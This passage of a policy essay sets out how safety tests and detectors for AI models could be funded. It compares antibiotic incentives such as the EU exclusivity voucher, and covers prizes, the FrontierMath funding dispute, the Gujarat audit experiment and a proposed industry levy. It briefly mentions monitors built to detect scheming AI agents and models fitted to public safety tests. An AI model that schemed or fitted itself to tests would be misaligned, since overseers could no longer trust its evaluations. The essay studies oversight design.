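The other is the contribution from users. Kremer and colleagues value it for products that are still far off, because it checks that a product meets a real need as well as a technical specification. An AI scheme could get the same check without charging for each use, by paying out only if three developers or regulators each agree to spend $100,000 a year on access.

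Kremer and colleagues also warn that when an invention is still far off, saving part of the fund for later entrants gives firms less reason to be first. In AI, that drawback has to be weighed against the benefit of having several independent tests, since each would be used less.

### Market entry rewards

A market entry reward is a lump sum or series of payments that a developer receives when a regulator approves a qualifying drug. Unlike most prizes, it is open to every drug that qualifies, and the developer normally has to keep supplying the drug. The best-known proposals are for about $1 billion a drug. A British government review led by the economist Jim O'Neill suggested $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion in 2016, and DRIVE-AB, a European research project, settled on $1 billion in 2018. Outterson's later estimate was about twice as high.

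*Antibiotics—From There to Where?* describes two versions of the reward. Under DRIVE-AB's version, the developer would keep its income from sales and so still have a reason to sell more. In the fully delinked version, the developer earns little or nothing from sales, so the reward has to be larger. *Current economic and regulatory challenges in developing antibiotics for Gram-negative bacteria* expresses doubt that governments could sustain such payments.

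With a lump sum, the developer bears the risk of failure until approval, and the funder bears it afterwards. If the hypothetical test loses value faster than expected, the funder has already spent its $12 million. The developer also has less reason to write new questions once it has been paid. A lump sum is better suited to a finished detector whose code the funder can take over and run itself.

### The European exclusivity voucher

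The European Union has chosen a reward that needs no payment from a public budget. Its new pharmaceutical law creates a transferable exclusivity voucher that companies can earn from 23 December 2026, although most of the law applies only from December 2028 (Europa Press, *La UE publica la reforma farmacéutica*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency (EMA) is consulting on the detailed guidance until 31 January 2027.

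Crowell & Moring's *The New EU "Pharma Package"* (2026), a law firm's guide to the agreed text, lists the conditions for a voucher. The drug must act against an organism that resists several drugs and bring a significant clinical benefit. It must also either work differently from every drug authorised in the EU or contain a new active substance that treats a serious or life-threatening infection. The company must disclose the direct funding it received for the research and show that it can supply the EU. It must also apply for approval in the EU first, or within 180 days of applying elsewhere.

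The voucher gives one medicine an extra year of data protection. During that year, makers of generic copies can't use the original's trial results to get their own products approved. The company can use the voucher on the antibiotic itself or on another of its medicines, or it can sell the voucher once to another company. The buyer is likely to be a company with a medicine that sells well and is about to face competition.

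Suppose a heart drug brings in €250 million a year. Without the voucher, health services would spend €150 million on the drug and its copies in the following year, of which €100 million would go to the original maker. With the voucher, they would spend €250 million, all of it on the original. The maker would gain €150 million, so it would pay up to that amount for the voucher. Health services would lose €100 million and the makers of copies €50 million. The antibiotic developer's reward would therefore come from people who pay for heart drugs.

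The law limits this cost in several ways. A company can use the voucher on a medicine other than the antibiotic only in the fifth or sixth year of that medicine's data protection, so that makers of copies have some warning. The medicine's annual EU sales must not have exceeded €490 million in any of its first four years. A voucher expires after five years. If it is sold, the companies must disclose the price, according to Hogan Lovells' *Transferable Exclusivity Voucher for priority antimicrobials under the EU Pharma Law Package*. The EU will grant at most five vouchers and will stop after 15 years unless it votes to extend the scheme.

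Estimates of the cost of a voucher differ widely. The European Commission put it at €294 million, and the value to the antibiotic's developer at €413 million. *A forward-looking assessment of the impact of introducing transferable exclusivity vouchers* (Wilsdon, Armstrong and Yuan, 2025) estimates the cost at €162 million, based on the 21 medicines that could use a voucher in 2027, whose forecast sales averaged €257 million. GSK and the drug industry's European trade body, EFPIA, paid for the study. The real cost may be somewhat higher, because the study assumed that companies could use the voucher only in the fifth year.

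### For and against the voucher

The voucher's main attraction is that 27 governments don't have to find money for it every year. Its cost spreads automatically across the EU, and Wilsdon and colleagues estimate that it ranges from about €40 million in Germany to €0.2 million in Malta. It also pays the developer the same amount whether doctors use the new antibiotic heavily or save it. In the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), a German research network welcomes combining vouchers to reward invention with voluntary joint subscriptions to keep drugs available.

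But the reward depends on which other medicines are in their fifth or sixth year of protection when the voucher goes on sale, which nobody can predict when research begins. It has little to do with how good the antibiotic is. *To Push or To Pull?* objects that patients with other illnesses, such as cancer, may have to wait longer for cheap copies of their medicines. *Unmet medical needs definition and incentives* reports that the drug companies consulted strongly favoured the proposal, while the public bodies, patients and clinicians expected it to overpay developers.

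It could also overpay the companies that buy vouchers. If a voucher is worth €200 million to one company and €120 million to the next highest bidder, it will probably sell for little more than €120 million. The buyer keeps nearly €80 million, although the public in effect pays the full €200 million. *Strengthening incentives for novel antimicrobials in the EU General Pharmaceutical Legislation* (2025), by the industry group EFPIA, argues that the sales limit makes this worse by reducing the number of bidders. EFPIA has an interest in removing the limit, but its reasoning is sound. Even at the Commission's higher value, a voucher would provide less than a third of the €1.3 billion that EFPIA considers the EU's fair share of the reward for a new antibiotic.

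The voucher also does little to ensure continued supply. Crowell & Moring explain that the Commission can revoke it if the company fails to meet a request for supply, but only before the company transfers it. A developer that has sold its voucher could later decide that supplying Europe isn't worth the expense, as Cipla did with plazomicin.

### A regulatory privilege for AI safety work

Nobody appears to have proposed a transferable voucher for building AI safety tools. The nearest idea is in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), which would have governments insure AI companies against catastrophes and charge lower fees to those that reduce the risk. A company would earn the lower fee through safety work but couldn't sell it, as it could a transferable voucher. The paper would also let companies jointly choose safety research to fund, with the government adding more money to projects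 that attract many contributors. Under the standard formula for this kind of matching, a project would receive $10 million in total if ten companies gave $100,000 each, but no top-up if one company gave $1 million.

American drug law has a precedent for rewarding companies with a privilege they can sell. Since 2007, the developer of a drug for certain neglected diseases has received a voucher that typically shortens the review of another drug by about four months. *Priorities for the Priority Review Voucher* (Ridley, 2017) reports that the first four vouchers sold went for an average of $200 million.

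An AI regulator could offer something similar, but it would have to be careful about what it gave away. Suppose every new model must pass the hypothetical test before release, and the builder of a safety tool earns one exemption that it can sell. On the earlier figures, one model in 50 has a serious fault, the test catches half of these faults, and each fault would do $250 million of harm. Exempting an average model would cost the public $2.5 million in expected harm. But the exempted model would probably be riskier than average, because an exemption is worth most to a company that expects its model to fail. If one in five exempted models had a serious fault, the expected harm would be $25 million per exemption.

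The European voucher makes people pay more for a medicine that has passed its safety checks, whereas an AI exemption would expose them to a model that hasn't. A faster review is less risky than an exemption because the standard stays the same, but it requires enough staff to work quickly without becoming careless or delaying other reviews.

A regulator might offer cheap computing power instead. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models developers racing to build a new system and finds that subsidising the more safety-conscious ones does not reliably make the outcome safer, particularly if they are only slightly more careful than their competitors. A subsidised developer can use the extra computing power to make its model more capable. If a funder can raise the money, cash is a safer reward than any of these privileges.

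### Large prizes for AI safety

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) suggested rewards of millions or even billions of dollars for breakthroughs in AI safety. A fuller proposal followed in 2026, when the field was expecting very large donations from the founders of Anthropic. It would offer a prize of $100 million or more, a commitment to buy safety products, and bounties of $50,000 to $500,000 for smaller results. Its main argument is that only 30 to 60 people do serious grant-making in AI safety, too few to assess in advance all the projects those donations could fund, whereas a prize lets anyone compete and pays only for success.

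This saves less work than it seems to when the prize is for a reserve tool, because someone still has to choose a target, prepare secret models or questions, and check every year that the winning tool works. The proposal doesn't specify what the $100 million would reward, which is the hardest part to decide. Netflix could measure success with a single number that was hard to fake. If the AI prize used a public safety test, entrants would have a strong incentive to fit their models to it, as Chen and colleagues' automated researchers did. The proposal also lists publicity as a benefit of prizes. Publicizing the goal does no harm, but a secret detector would lose its value if the winner had to explain it publicly.

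The purchase commitment would add to the price that AI companies pay for the early use of qualifying products. That makes sense for secure computing facilities, one of its examples, because using them more doesn't make them less secure. It could also work for audits, as long as auditors bring new material each time. For a private test or a detector, it would pay the maker to wear out its own product, so donors should buy access instead. (In a comment on Stan's *How to start an advance market commitment (AMC)*, a reader mentions a group that was considering a commitment to buy AI safety "credits". Unless a credit stood for something other than use, it would have the same fault.)

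The bounties are the most promising part. One bounty would pay for repeating a published experiment, which is useful to everyone, easy to check and doesn't make any safety tool less valuable. A bounty for a new benchmark would be a reasonable way to get a public practice set, but not the secret questions that go with it.

Small research groups may not be able to wait for any of these payments, so the 2026 proposal is right to keep grants alongside the new schemes. The table shows which tools each form of payment suits.

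| Form of payment | Who loses if the attempt fails | Effect on use and secrecy | AI safety tools it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Funder | None, unless the funder requires publication | Early research on detectors; small groups with no capital |
| Public prize or bounty | Builders | No reward for use; usually requires publication | Repeated experiments, public practice tests, training methods that keep reasoning readable |
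| Private prize with instalments | Builders at first, then shared | No reward for use; method stays secret | Detectors that nobody has yet built |
| Purchase promise per use | Builders | Rewards heavy use | Secure computing and other tools that don't wear out |
| Purchase promise for access | Builders | No reward for use | Private tests that are nearly ready |
| Market entry reward | Builders until delivery, then funder | No reward for use if fully delinked | Finished detectors that the funder can run itself |
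| Transferable privilege | Builders, who also can't predict its value | No reward for use, but others bear the cost | None, if the privilege weakens a safety check |
| Subscription | Maker until the contract starts, then shared | No reward for use; needs a cap on runs | Private tests that need new questions every year |

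## Choosing who should pay

When a tool protects many people, each of them has a reason to let the others pay for it, which economists call free riding. Suppose ten AI companies, with one release each, share the hypothetical private test, which needs a payment of $12 million, or $1.2 million each if they split it equally. The test is worth $2 million to the company that releases first and $1.26 million to the one that releases last, so all ten gain by paying. But if the last company refuses, the other nine owe $1.33 million each, slightly more than the test is worth to the ninth. If the ninth drops out too, the remaining eight owe $1.5 million each, which is too much for the eighth, and so on until nobody pays. If the companies instead paid in proportion to their benefit, the arrangement would still work even if the last three refused.

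The test is probably worth much less than this to the companies themselves, because most of its value comes from preventing harm to other people. The earlier estimate of $2 million per release was $2.5 million of harm avoided, minus $0.49 million for delays to sound models. A company that expects to bear only a tenth of the harm gains $0.25 million from the test and loses $0.49 million, so it would rather not take the test even if it were free. A company would have to bear about a fifth of the harm to break even. A voluntary scheme therefore has to rely on something else, such as a company's reputation or its staff's concern about safety.

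### How countries could divide the cost of an antibiotic

Governments can free ride on one another's payments for new antibiotics too. The usual remedy is to divide a global sum in proportion to the size of each economy. Goh and colleagues' target of $363 million a year for each new drug would divide roughly as follows:

| Payer | Share of the combined economy | Yearly payment |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | $180 million |
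| European Union | 33% | $120 million |
| Japan | 7% | $25 million |
| United Kingdom | 6% | $22 million |
| Canada | 4% | $14 million |

The United States has not passed the PASTEUR Act, its proposed subscription law. Without the American share, the other payers' contributions total about $180 million, well below the $258 million at the bottom of Goh and colleagues' range. To fill the gap, every other payer would have to double its share. Britain's would rise from about £17 million to £34 million, which is more than the roughly £24 million that a drug in the top British band will earn across the UK.

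American hospitals would still buy some of the drug by the dose, which would fill part of the gap. But the company would then continue to earn more in its largest market by selling more doses.

Britain might gain even by paying double, since OHE's estimated return of $11 per dollar would still be about $5.50. A government may still refuse to pay, hoping that the United States will agree to pay first. Countries could also each pledge to pay only if total pledges reach 80% of the target, but they cannot reach that threshold while a country with half the combined economy stays out.

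AI has fewer potential payers, which should make agreement easier, but it also means that one large company's refusal could do as much damage as America's.

### A developer that pays for its own test

The developer being tested is the easiest payer to find. It has plenty of money, controls access to the model, and has engineers who can help build the test. But it may ask for harmful concessions in return.

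FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Leading models solved under 2% of them when Epoch announced the test in November 2024. In December, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had scored 25%. The public learned only then that OpenAI had paid for the test. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to disclose this. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complained that people who had written problems for the test had not known either.

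Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, but for a set of 50 still in preparation it would receive only the problems. Epoch could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the questions to anyone else. Epoch accepted that it should have told its contributors more, and promised to disclose funding and access from the start in future.

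None of this shows that OpenAI cheated. It had paid for the independent test, but it also had a verbal agreement with Epoch not to train on the problems. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said that Epoch "can't vouch for it" until it had run its own test on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

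The 50 held-out problems are a limited safeguard, because a company that has the problems can hire mathematicians to solve them and because the set is small. If a model's true score is 25%, its scores on those 50 problems and on the other 250 can easily differ by 13 points by chance, so only a large gap would be informative.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum proposed minimum conditions for independent evaluation. According to Dave and colleagues, these cover access to the model, pay that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should withdraw because of a conflict of interest. Such conditions would help, but the complaints about FrontierMath concerned the payer's ownership of the questions, its access to the answers and its control over disclosure. If the company being tested is also paying for a reserve tool, the contract should deny it all three. Even with a rule on outcome-based pay,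 an evaluator would still want the same client's business next year.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence that the payer affects the findings comes from pollution control. In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain factories must have a yearly audit by a private firm, which they choose and pay themselves. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment with the state's regulator on 473 such plants. About half stayed in the old system. For the rest, the researchers made four changes:

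1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900) from a central pool. Plants in the old system paid about 24,000, which was less than a proper audit usually cost.
3. Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure a random 20% of the auditors' readings again.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

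In the old system, 29% of audits reported pollution as within the legal limit when it was above the limit in the repeat measurement. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some firms worked in both systems at once and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not come from using better firms. Pollution itself fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them.

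The experiment cannot show how much of this came from the change of payer, because the researchers made all the changes together. They argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody repeats the measurements, a plant can secretly pay its assigned auditor for a good report. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business. Comparisons outside the randomised design suggest that paying auditors for accuracy had some effect of its own.

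The old system already had rules that looked strict. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Tech Policy Press' plan for AI assessments also includes rotation. The Gujarat results suggest that rotation does little if the next auditor also needs to please the client.

Running a private AI test a second time wears it out further, whereas measuring a chimney's pollution again wears out nothing. A checker could instead rescore the model's recorded answers, which doesn't use up the test, and repeat the run only if something looked wrong.

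### Six companies hire their own auditors

Leading American AI companies are about to adopt an arrangement that resembles Gujarat's old system. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed a White House accord that included independent audits. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball describes the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

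The deadlines were set in December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards in place and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. All of this is voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

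So each company will hire its own auditor. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, Fortune, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire a firm that helped design the controls under review, or agree on a scope that leaves out the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits and would presumably benefit from stricter rules, but the Gujarat results support her concern. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that auditors who do the job properly need protection from cheaper rivals who don't. The Gujarat results support this too, since plants there could buy a report for less than it cost to take the measurements.

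More audits could also wear out shared tests sooner. If the six companies' auditors all used the hypothetical private test, which loses 5% of its strength with each use, one run per company each year would remove 26% of its strength, and two runs would remove 46%. Desai welcomes a new American scheme for certifying AI agents, which repeats its tests every quarter. If the six auditors tested quarterly with one fixed set of questions, the set would lose 71% of its strength in a year.

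Much of an audit, such as reading security logs or checking that a company followed its own rules, doesn't use up a test's value. For the parts that do, the auditor, the regulator and the company's customers could all rely on a single run of the test. Each auditor could instead write its own test, but that would cost about six times as much and make the companies' results hard to compare.

### The AI Safety Fund

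Developers can also pay jointly, so that no evaluator depends solely on the company it is testing. They have tried this on a small scale with the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up in October 2023 with four philanthropic donors. Together they contributed more than $10 million. The second of the fund's two rounds of grants, in December 2025, gave more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. One grant went to Apollo Research to build monitors that detect scheming by AI agents without access to the agents' internal workings.

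The fund is too small to maintain many reserve tools. At the draft subscription price of $2 million a year, one test would use up the fund's original $10 million in five years.

The fund's independence has also weakened. The Meridian Institute, a separate organisation, managed it until Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, then took over and plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent obstacles in safety and security. That may be a good use of the money, and an industry body is a reasonable manager for research grants. But if a fund pays for judgements on developers' models, those developers must not be able to replace its manager or cut off its income.

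### Governments

A government can tax everyone who benefits, which solves the free-rider problem within its borders. England's antibiotic budget of £100 million a year shows that a government will spend heavily on products it hopes to use sparingly.

Governments can also get access to models for testing. In May 2026 the US Commerce Department announced agreements to test powerful models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Governments can keep the test questions secret too. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a US government programme that evaluates models on blind data.

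The main weakness is political pressure. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre is supposed to be independent, but officials there were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026). Even if the request changes no test results, it gives developers reason to wonder who will see theirs, and the public reason to wonder whether a favoured company would be tested fairly. A new government may also cut the budget. A tool held in reserve would be an easy target even if it was doing its job, because few people would notice its absence at first.

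### Philanthropy

Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* argues for philanthropic funding because basic safety research benefits everyone, and companies often have weaker incentives to do it than to improve their products. Donors can also act before governments do. In November 2023, Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for tests of AI agents. Its *Request for Proposals* from the next round reports that British and American government institutes had already used two of the resulting tests, Cybench and LAB-Bench, to examine leading models before release.

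LAB-Bench also shows why one grant isn't enough. By the time of that second call, a model had matched or beaten human experts in two of the five categories examined. A donor would have to keep paying for new questions, but calls for proposals are temporary, and this one closed in April 2025.

Donors may also want different things from a test. Open Philanthropy preferred finely graded scores, which help researchers track a model's progress. The maker of a reserve tool could record these scores for the donor and still tell the developer only whether the model passed.

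Evaluators funded by donors still depend on AI companies for access to models. METR, for example, runs on donations but has received model access and free computing credits from companies it has worked with. A company that disliked its findings could stop cooperating. Rules can help. The EU's code of practice says companies should give outside evaluators free access to models that could pose systemic risks, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026).

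The institute in that headline is AVERI, which took part in the double-blind test of Gemini. The Decoder reported that it had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, enough for 14 staff. Its donors include employees of leading AI companies. They may well want their employers to face more scrutiny, as AVERI's founder says, but many such employees also own shares whose value could fall after a bad audit. Donors' beliefs can also make people distrust an evaluator, so that it loses influence even if its work is careful. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety work.

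### Insurers and customers

In 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery, killing one person. More than 20 business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers. It grew into the TÜV, Germany's safety inspection system. Tech Policy Press uses this history to argue that insurers could support AI assessments by charging less to companies that undergo them.

An insurer wants an accurate test because it pays for whatever the test misses, but only up to the limit of the policy. If the policy covers only $20 million of the $250 million loss in the earlier example, the test saves the insurer $0.2 million per release instead of $2.5 million. The worst AI accidents might also affect many customers at once, which would make them hard to insure. Tech Policy Press concludes that insurance will work only if the law clearly assigns responsibility for harm.

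Customers have a similar problem. A hospital that buys an AI system wants to know that it is safe, but it gains the same protection if another hospital demands the test. Only a very large buyer, such as a national health service, is likely to find it worth paying for the test on its own.

### A levy with an independent buyer

Each payer has a different weakness:

| Payer | Money | Independence | Staying power | Access to models |
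|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer being tested | Ample | Poor | Lasts while the developer wants the result | Full, on its own terms |
| Developers jointly | Ample if compulsory | Depends on who controls the fund | Poor if voluntary | Good, if payment comes with a duty to cooperate |
| Government | Ample | Good towards companies, less so towards politicians | Depends on budgets and elections | By agreement or law |
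| Philanthropy | Moderate | Good, apart from donors' ties | Depends on donors' interests | Whatever companies allow |
| Insurers and customers | Limited by their own stake | Good | Good where the law makes someone liable | A condition of cover or purchase |

A combination of funders could work better than any single one. Developers would pay a compulsory levy, since they have the most money. An independent body would spend it, so that developers could not choose who judges them. Governments and philanthropists would pay for early research, including the many attempts that fail, and the levy would pay only for tools that work.

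Tech Policy Press proposed in 2025 that each leading company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million. Its fund would choose and pay the assessors. For reserve tools, the body should also hold the contracts with the toolmakers and decide when anyone may use a tool. Its yearly budget might look like this:

| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Subscriptions to five private tests | $10 million |
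| Prize payments for two detectors, averaged over three years | $10 million |
| Computing for 12 releases, at $26,000 for each of the seven tools | $2 million |
| Reviewers, repeat checks and storage of sealed questions | $2 million |
| Auditors, staff and lawyers | $4 million |
| Reserve | $2 million |

If six developers spend a combined $300 billion a year, a levy of 0.01% would raise the full $30 million. That is a fifth of the rate in the original proposal, which was meant to cover a much broader range of assessments. Doubling the rate in the first year would create a reserve large enough to cover another year if payments stopped.

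Before each release, the process would be:

1. The developer tells the body which decision it has to make, and the body checks that it has runs left under the access rules.
2. The body picks an auditor at random from those qualified to use the relevant tools, and pays a fixed fee.
3. The auditor runs the tools in a secure enclave.
4. The developer and the regulator learn whether the model passed.
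5. For one run in five, a second team scores the recorded answers again. Auditors who make serious mistakes lose future work.

Basing the levy on all the computing that a developer uses for its own models, owned or rented, would be fairer than basing it on capital spending. A company that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, while a cloud company may build data centres mainly for other people's work. Charging per run would be simple, but a developer could then cut its bill by skipping tests.

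### What could go wrong, and what critics would prefer

The developers might gain control of the body that judges them. They know the most about the models, they would ask for seats on its board, and they could threaten to fight the levy if they disliked its choices. To prevent this, the law could fix the levy's rate for several years and bar the developers' current employees and shareholders from decisions about tools and auditors. That would exclude many of the people with the best technical knowledge, so the body would have to pay well to hire those who remain eligible.

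If a single buyer's experts favour one kind of detector, toolmakers will build that kind, and a weakness in it could affect every company's tests. It would also be safer to split the sealed questions among different reviewers, because storing them together would let one thief ruin five tests at once.

There may be too few good auditors to choose from. If only three firms can test for sabotage, choosing one at random does little to prevent favours. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. A firm's expertise could therefore become outdated quickly.

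A foreign developer outside the levy would still be a free rider if the tools' results helped others to build safer models, because it would benefit without paying. The body could test an outsider's model without its cooperation if the weights were public, but would need that cooperation to test a closed model. Refusing to test outsiders' models until they paid would put pressure on them, but it would also harm the people who use those models.

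Accurate results may also have no effect. Gujarat's dirtiest plants risked penalties, but an AI company whose model fails a test might release it anyway unless a regulator can block the release.

Auditing firms would probably prefer a lighter system, in which companies still choose their auditors but under stricter professional rules. Desai proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest, published methods and independent quality reviews. This could start sooner than a levy, and she is right that an expensive system could shut out smaller developers. But certificates and the threat of losing them did not keep Gujarat's auditors honest while the plants paid them. If companies keep choosing their auditors, the most important addition is probably repeat checks by someone the companies don't pay.

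A government institute could also buy the tools with tax money. This would need no new levy, and the institute could combine the tests with secret information about threats. This option makes sense where the public trusts the institute and its budget is secure. In the United States, the recent requests for informal reports to the White House are a reason to prefer a separate body, at least for results that could embarrass the government.

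A third group would rely on liability. A developer that had to pay for all the harm its models caused would value the hypothetical test at the full $2 million per release, and would have good reason to buy it without any levy. Officials wouldn't need to choose the tools. But a court can't collect $250 million from a company that has only $20 million, so the developers with the fewest assets would still have little reason to pay for a test.
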